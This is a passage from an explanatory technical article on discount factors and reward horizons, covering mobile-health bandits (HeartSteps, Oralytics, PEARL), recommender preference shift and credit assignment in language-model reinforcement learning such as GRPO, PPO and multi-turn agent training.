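If the app sends a suggestion at every opportunity, the dosage climbs toward 20. Each message's contribution halves in about 13.5 decision times, or a little under three days.

A plain bandit would favor a suggestion whenever its expected immediate gain is above zero. HeartSteps requires the gain to exceed a threshold that depends on the dosage:

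η(X) = γ·[ H(X, no message) − H(X, message) ]

H is the expected discounted reward from the next decision time onward. If a suggestion would reduce discounted future reward by 0.1, the algorithm favors sending it only when the expected immediate gain is above 0.1. Because the gain is uncertain, the algorithm sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated probability that the gain exceeds η, kept between 10% and 80%. The burden term therefore affects the choice of action but does not change the reward itself.

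The algorithm recalculates H every night by solving a Bellman equation for a very simple model of the user. In this model, messages affect the future only through the dosage, and everything else, such as location and weather, is a fresh random draw each time. γ = 0.9 performed best in all three rounds of the simulations used to choose γ. With five decisions a day, this value gives a horizon of about two days.

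A full reinforcement learning algorithm would have to learn, from 90 days of noisy step counts, how a person's whole situation changes from one decision to the next. Liao and colleagues also cite findings that a discount factor near 1 makes learning slow and unreliable. Their simple model estimates the delayed effect more crudely, but its estimates vary less by chance.

In simulations based on the first version's data, the algorithm earned more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of 37 users. The standard bandit also lacked a correction for errors in the model of baseline activity, so the burden term may account for only part of the advantage.

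The first eight pilot users took 125 more steps on average in the half hour after each decision time than they had in their first week, before the suggestions began. The pilot had no control group, so this increase could have other causes, such as the season or the novelty of the app.

The data from two of these users revealed problems with the algorithm. For one user, the estimated effect of suggestions fell below zero, yet the algorithm still sent them with a probability between 20% and 40%. The other user responded well at first and began to lose interest around July 10, but the probability of a suggestion didn't start to drop until about July 16. Liao and colleagues concluded that the burden term reacted too slowly and began revising the algorithm.

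They also recalculated the second user's probabilities without the burden term and found them higher, though by less than they had hoped. This does not show how a plain bandit would have affected that user, because a plain bandit would probably have sent more messages from the start, and the user might have lost interest sooner.

A plain bandit can still send fewer messages once they stop working, because its estimate of their immediate effect falls. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the second HeartSteps study, describes nightly updates that reduce the chance of a suggestion when a user becomes less responsive. The burden term is meant to reduce suggestions before the user becomes less responsive.

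### Oralytics: a penalty inside the reward

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, does put the burden term in the reward. It works with an electric toothbrush and decides twice a day, before the user's usual brushing times, whether to send an encouraging message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

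R = Q − C

Q is the number of seconds of brushing, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is zero if the app sends no message. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁·[ B > 111 and A > 0.5 ] + ξ₂·[ A > 0.8 ]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. B is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and A is the share of recent decision times with a message. Both are weighted toward recent days. The designers planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

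For example, if someone has averaged 115 seconds of brushing and received messages 60% of the time, another message reduces the reward by 100, so it would have to add more than 100 seconds to be worthwhile. This nearly rules it out. Someone who brushes poorly and has received just as many messages incurs no penalty.

The formulas for A and B use γ = 13/14 to weight past messages and past brushing. Someone reading the code could easily mistake this γ for a discount on future reward.

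Trella and colleagues present the penalty, C, as a crude proxy for the expected future value lost by sending a message, the same quantity that sets the threshold in HeartSteps. A plain contextual bandit treats this loss as always zero. C instead sets it to a rough guess based on expert judgment, so the algorithm has no extra quantities to learn.

They avoided full reinforcement learning partly because each user provides only 140 decisions and brushing data are very noisy. They also needed an algorithm that would run reliably, because researchers cannot easily change it once a clinical trial has begun. During the trial, the decision service went down twice for two days, affecting 23 and then 24 participants, whose apps used the last schedule they had received.

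In simulations, the algorithm with no penalty produced the least brushing in every setting. However, the simulated users became less responsive under the same conditions, and at the same thresholds, that trigger the penalty. The earlier brushing data could not show whether real users behave this way, because it came from people who had received no messages. The simulations do not test the experts' guess that they do, so they support using the penalty only if that guess is right.

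### What the Oralytics trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. Trella, Zhang and colleagues examined what the algorithm had learned, using the 72 participants with usable data. For each of 16 situations, they reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation where messages had no advantage in that situation, then compared the results with the real trial.

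The algorithm learned that messages helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned not to send them in the morning to people who brushed for about 100 seconds, had received messages 45% of the time and had opened the app. In a third situation, an apparent benefit was probably due to chance.

The second finding is weak evidence that messages burden people who brush well, because the algorithm learned from a reward that already included the designers' penalty. A brushing average of 100 seconds and a message rate of 45% are both just below the planned thresholds, but the algorithm's linear model cannot represent a sharp threshold, so it may have spread the penalty to nearby situations.

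This paper does not report whether the app improved brushing, because the health results belong to a separate analysis. Every participant had the same algorithm with the same kind of penalty, so the trial cannot show how many messages a plain bandit would have sent or how users would have reacted to them.

Poor timing may have mattered more than a short horizon. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 69 participants, the app sent a message in 34.3% of the half-day windows. In 47.6% of the 1,808 windows with both a message and brushing, the person had already brushed when the message arrived. Those messages came too late to affect that brushing session, whatever reward the algorithm used. A new randomized trial is testing an algorithm that learns when each person brushes and adjusts the timing.

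### A larger trial without a burden term

The PEARL trial tested a bandit with a short-term reward and no burden term. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no trial messages. The others received one message a day, selected at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a contextual bandit. The bandit's reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the user's usual number.

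This bandit chose the theme of each message and whether to send it in the morning or the afternoon. It could not choose how many to send, so it could not overload users in the way the HeartSteps and Oralytics designers feared.

| Bandit group compared with | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

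All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, only the difference from the group without messages was significant, and the methods section does not list that comparison among its four primary ones. The trial is good evidence that a one-day reward can increase activity for a month, and weaker evidence that personalization still helps in the second month.

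The smaller differences in month 2 could mean that users were getting tired of the messages. In a separate model of the daily data, the bandit group's advantage over the group without messages shrank by an estimated 0.6 steps per day, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2. Over 60 days, a loss of 3.4 steps per day would add up to about 200 steps, enough to erase the benefit. The trial therefore leaves open whether the benefit faded substantially.

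The group without messages had the highest withdrawal rate, at 13.5%, which is some evidence that the messages were not a heavy burden. But the step analysis included only 7,711 participants, partly because it required enough data from every month. It may have left out people who lost interest and stopped wearing the device.

### Do click-maximizing systems change what people want?

In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues, and Krueger and colleagues, recommenders shifted users' interests, but the researchers had programmed the users to change in response to what they saw. The deployments provide more realistic evidence, though most of it is indirect.

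The first HeartSteps study supports part of the concern. People responded less to the app's walking suggestions after many recent messages. Because the app sent suggestions at random, this is unlikely to be only a result of which users received more, and repeated exposure probably changed how people reacted. But a weaker response is not the same as a new preference, and here people responded less to what the app promoted, whereas the usual fear about recommenders is that people come to want more of what the system shows them.

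LinUCB could not influence any visitor in Yahoo's replay test, so its entire gain in clicks came from matching articles to interests that people already had. This weakens a common argument for preference shift, which treats rising clicks as a sign that a system has changed its users. But a live system could make the same gain in the same way and still change its users' interests over time.

A direct test would assign people, not page views, to click-maximizing or random recommendations for several months. Both groups would then see the same randomly chosen articles. If their clicks differed, the earlier recommendations had probably changed what they wanted to read. A third group, whose recommender maximized predicted long-term engagement, would show whether a longer horizon makes the change larger, as it did in the simulations.

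## Horizons in the training of language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training the model on large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its responses. They usually score only the finished response, for example by checking the answer to a math problem or by using a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer.

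Researchers describe this training in two ways, and *From r to Q* (2024) sets out both. In the first, training is a contextual bandit problem in which the prompt is the context, the whole response is one action and the score is the reward. In the second, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score. Training therefore seems to have a horizon of one step in the bandit description and thousands of steps in the token-level description.

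### Why the two descriptions agree

Suppose a response of T tokens earns a score of R. A bandit learner that uses a policy gradient changes its policy in the direction

R · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update equals

the sum over t of R · ∇ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

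In the token-level description, the learner weights each token's term by the return from that token on, which is γ^(T−t)·R. With γ = 1, this return is R for every token, so the two updates are identical.

The bandit description therefore does not impose a short horizon within the response. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the first token gets full credit for a result 10,000 steps later. The same happens in the corridor if a complete walk counts as one action. A bandit learner then compares a reward of 0.1 for the side exit with a reward of 1 for the walk, and chooses the walk.

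The bandit description leaves out everything after the response. In single-response training, this omission does not affect the score, because the next prompt comes from a fixed data set whatever the model writes. After deployment, a response does affect what the user types next, but no training update has taken that into account.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that crediting every token with a single score given at the end of the response, rather than with its own contribution, does not bias the update. Suppose the first half of a response contributes 1 to the score and the second half contributes 2. A token at the start of the second half can affect only the 2, but the learner credits it with all 3. The extra 1 is the same whichever token the model picks at that point, so it cancels on average, though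 it adds noise.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Responses have a limited length, so the return is finite without a discount, and researchers rarely try other values of γ. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), methods that learn a value for each token typically use the token-level description, while methods that compare whole responses often use the bandit description.

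### How GRPO and PPO assign credit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, has no critic. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Sample a group of responses and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
3. Make every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

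If one of four responses is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a useless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. Over many samples, detours appear in both correct and incorrect responses, and their credit tends to average out. The final score affects the first token in a single update because it doesn't have to pass through a chain of value estimates.

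PPO normally uses a critic, which estimates the final score from an unfinished response. With γ = 1, the advantage of token t is

δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …, where δ(t) = r(t) + V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

At λ = 1, this reduces to R − V(s(t)). If the critic's estimate of success was 60% before a token, and the response turns out to be correct, the token's advantage is 0.4. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's estimate, so a token that raises the estimate from 60% to 70% has an advantage of 0.1. Between these values, the advantage mixes the final score with the critic's later estimates, as the λ-return does. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) gives the derivation.

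Many developers use λ = 0.95, a default from robotics and video games. With this value, the final score keeps only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens before the end of a response and almost none 1,000 tokens before the end. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO with this default failed on math problems that need long reasoning. Responses became much shorter early in training, and scores fell.

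They identify two causes. First, developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses and gives unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimate therefore tends to rise as a response gets longer, which makes early tokens look better than they are and pushes the model towards short responses. Second, the critic's training targets used λ = 0.95, so the final score had little effect on its estimates for early tokens.

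Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed model and set λ = 1 for its targets, while allowing a lower λ for the policy. The model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6 to 49.0. The discount factor was 1 throughout, so it caused neither the failure nor the recovery.

*VAPO* (2025) also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response, setting it to 1 − 1/(0.05·l) for l tokens. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The model's math score fell from 60 to 45 without this adjustment, and to 33 without a separate λ for the critic.

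### Discounting for shorter answers

Discounting favors speed, as in the corridor, where each wasted step reduces the final reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses this effect to make language models reason more briefly. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses, the expected discounted reward for γ near 1 is approximately

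p · [1 − (1 − γ)·(L − 1)]

When γ is close enough to 1, differences in accuracy outweigh differences in length. The paper proves that a Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest accuracy of all available policies. Among policies with that accuracy, its correct responses are the shortest on average.

Three hypothetical policies illustrate the theorem and its limit:

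| Accuracy | Tokens per response | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 0.761 | 0.486 |
| 80% | 300 | 0.776 | 0.593 |
| 70% | 100 | 0.693 | 0.634 |

At γ = 0.9999, the learner selects the 300-token policy, which is as accurate as the 500-token one. At γ = 0.999, it selects a policy with a much shorter response and accuracy ten percentage points lower. The switch happens at about γ = 0.9993.

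In the experiments, the reward for a correct answer was γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and a separate reward for correct formatting had no discount. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on a test of grade-school math fell by about half a point to one point. The model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Four models were trained with GRPO, and each was compared with a version trained at γ = 1. The table shows six of the 12 comparisons.

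| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (grade-school math) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH (competition problems) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
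| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses were 13% to 43% shorter in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. The largest gains in accuracy, about ten points, were on a competition test with only a few dozen problems, so chance may explain part of them.

Accuracy stayed stable partly because the researchers considered only discounted settings that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy. From those, they picked the one with the shortest responses. A separate sweep with a smaller model confirmed that a γ too far below 1 reduces accuracy.

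Discounting shortened the models' responses but did not make them short-sighted, since they still write many tokens of reasoning that bring no reward until the answer is finished. How the discount was applied matters here, because GRPO gave every token in a response the same discounted result. This agrees with the full policy gradient, in which the outer factor γ^t and the return γ^(T−t)·R multiply to γ^T·R for every token. Token-level code that drops the outer factor would weight the first of 1,000 tokens by only 0.004% of the score at γ = 0.99, so early reasoning would get almost no direct credit.

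### Discounting after uncertain tokens

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, propose a discount that depends on how uncertain the model is. They measure uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that H = 0 means the model is sure of the next token and H = 1 means all tokens are equally likely. The weight of token t in the update is

exp(−α · [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(t)])

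With α = 0.5 and an average entropy of 0.02, the 200th token has a weight of about 14%. One version weights all responses this way, and another weights only those with a negative advantage, so that successful responses keep their full effect.

The method only gives late tokens less weight in the update, as the outer factor γ^t does. Despite "horizon" in its name, it does not limit how far ahead the model learns to optimize.

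Its benefits are also uncertain. On 500 grade-school math problems, a 3-billion-parameter model finished at 84.6% with ordinary GRPO, 84.8% with the first version and 84.6% with the second. The corresponding figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were 66.0%, 65.0% and 68.6%, with a margin of error of about four points. Chawla and colleagues report that the larger model's training reward was 3.6 times less variable with the second version than with GRPO. However, their results list exactly the same variance for GRPO at both model sizes, which is unlikely for separate runs, so the comparison may contain an error.

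### Kevin: discounting from one turn to the next

Many tasks take several turns, in which the model writes something, gets feedback and tries again. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. At each turn the model reasons, writes a kernel and gets feedback on whether it works and how fast it is. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation.

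One team training a language model to write kernels over several turns first gave each turn only the score of its own kernel, which amounts to γ = 0 between turns. This gave no credit to poor early kernels that led to better ones later. Giving every turn the best score of the whole attempt ignored what each turn had contributed. The team settled on rewarding each turn with a discounted sum of its own score and all later scores.

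Suppose the first kernel fails, the second works at half the standard speed and the third runs at 1.2 times the standard speed:

| Credit for | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (own score only) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| γ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Baronio and colleagues compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, and summing the discounted scores with taking the highest one. Training with the sum and γ = 0.4 gave weaker first attempts but the most improvement over eight turns. One possible reason is that at γ = 0.8, as the table shows, the failed first kernel gets more credit than the fast final one, partly because more turns follow it. The method compares credit across all the turns of a task, so a high γ may favor early turns whatever their quality.

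The final training run used γ = 0.4 and four turns. The tests allowed eight turns per attempt and 16 attempts per task. An attempt counts as correct if any of its kernels works. Its speed is that of its fastest correct kernel, or 0 if none works.

| Model | Correct, best of 16 | Speed, best of 16 | Correct, average | Speed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin (multi-turn training) | 82% | 1.10× | 46% | 0.40× |
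| Single-turn training | 82% | 0.85× | 45% | 0.35× |
| QwQ-32B before training | 56% | 0.53× | 11% | 0.08× |

Multi-turn training made the best kernels faster but did not make the model correct more often. The gain in speed is much smaller for an average attempt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting later turns, because the single-turn model was never trained to improve a kernel from feedback.

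### Discounts in current agent training

Multi-turn training now covers agents that write software, search the web and operate applications. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) describes a growing reliance on a single reward at the end of an interaction, which a program assigns after checking the final state of a database or file system. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that longer interactions make it harder to tell which turns deserve the credit.

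One solution is to treat the whole interaction as a single action and apply GRPO. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. To test lower values of γ, they used a variant of REINFORCE, with one response per step, to train a small model to guess a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the hidden number was larger or smaller. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. A trainer could probably get the same effect with GRPO by multiplying the final reward by γ once per turn, as the discounted-reasoning experiments did for tokens.

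The same pressure can do harm when a task needs many turns. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. A typical task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the others. Their method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards each turn by the change in the share of checks passed. They compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95 for this method and for GiGPO, an earlier method whose default is 0.95. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

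| Model size | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9B | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35B | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

The differences for the smallest model could be due to chance, but those for the largest are hard to dismiss. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the discount penalizes longer attempts. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 10-turn attempt gets 63% of the final reward, while the first turn of a successful 20-turn attempt gets 38%, so the model learns to use fewer turns. With the discount, ProCredit's attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the 4B model and 20% shorter for the 9B model. Most of the lost successes were on medium and hard tasks, where the model had learned to skip steps it needed.

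A γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 turns, which was apparently too short for these tasks. The γ needed to preserve accuracy depends on how much longer the successful attempts are than the failed shortcuts. The discounted-reasoning researchers avoided setting γ too low by searching for a value that preserved training accuracy. According to Ma and colleagues, GiGPO's default was set without such a test.

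Other methods estimate values for each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes Turn-PPO, which treats a whole response plus the environment's feedback as one step. *VETTA* (2026) learns two value estimates, one for complete responses and one for the tokens within them.

The turn limit can matter more than the discount. Recipes without a critic have no value estimate for what would have happened after the cutoff, so the update cannot take into account anything beyond it. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on real programming tasks. Raising the limit from 10 to 40 tool calls increased the trained model's success rate from 3% to 22%. The untrained model stayed at 3% to 4%, so the higher limit at test time does not by itself explain the gain.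 They also doubled the number of tokens allowed, which may account for part of the gain.

### What counts as a step, and what the reward predicts

Kevin's γ of 0.4 implies a horizon of 1.67 steps, shorter than that of almost any agent discussed so far. But a step is a whole turn of up to 16,384 tokens, later raised to about 22,000, and nothing inside a turn is discounted. The same γ means something very different in other units:

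| One step | Horizon at γ = 0.4 | Horizon at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.7 tokens | 20 tokens |
| A turn of 500 tokens | 833 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| A turn of 16,384 tokens | about 27,000 tokens | about 328,000 tokens |

Changing the step from a token to a long turn lengthens the horizon by a factor of more than 16,000, while raising γ from 0.4 to 0.95 lengthens it by a factor of 12. A discount factor reported without its step therefore gives little information about a language model's training. If the step is the whole interaction, everything the model does in it gets full credit for the final score, even with γ = 0.

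A person who rates a response to a request for financial advice may consider how the advice would turn out over several years. The rewards from a model trained on such ratings then reflect that forecast, even though the learner optimizes one response at a time, much as the overseer's approval does in *MONA*. The learner's horizon therefore depends on how far ahead the raters looked and how well they predicted.

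In ProCredit, the credit a turn gets depends on both the reward and γ. In the alarm task, changing the wake-up time passes one of three checks and earns about 0.17 immediately, so even a learner with γ = 0 between turns would learn to do it. Reading the list of alarms passes no check, so it earns nothing, although the agent may need the list to know what to change. At γ = 0, that turn would get no credit for the success it made possible, as with Kevin's early kernels, while at γ = 1 it gets the same credit as the turn that follows it.
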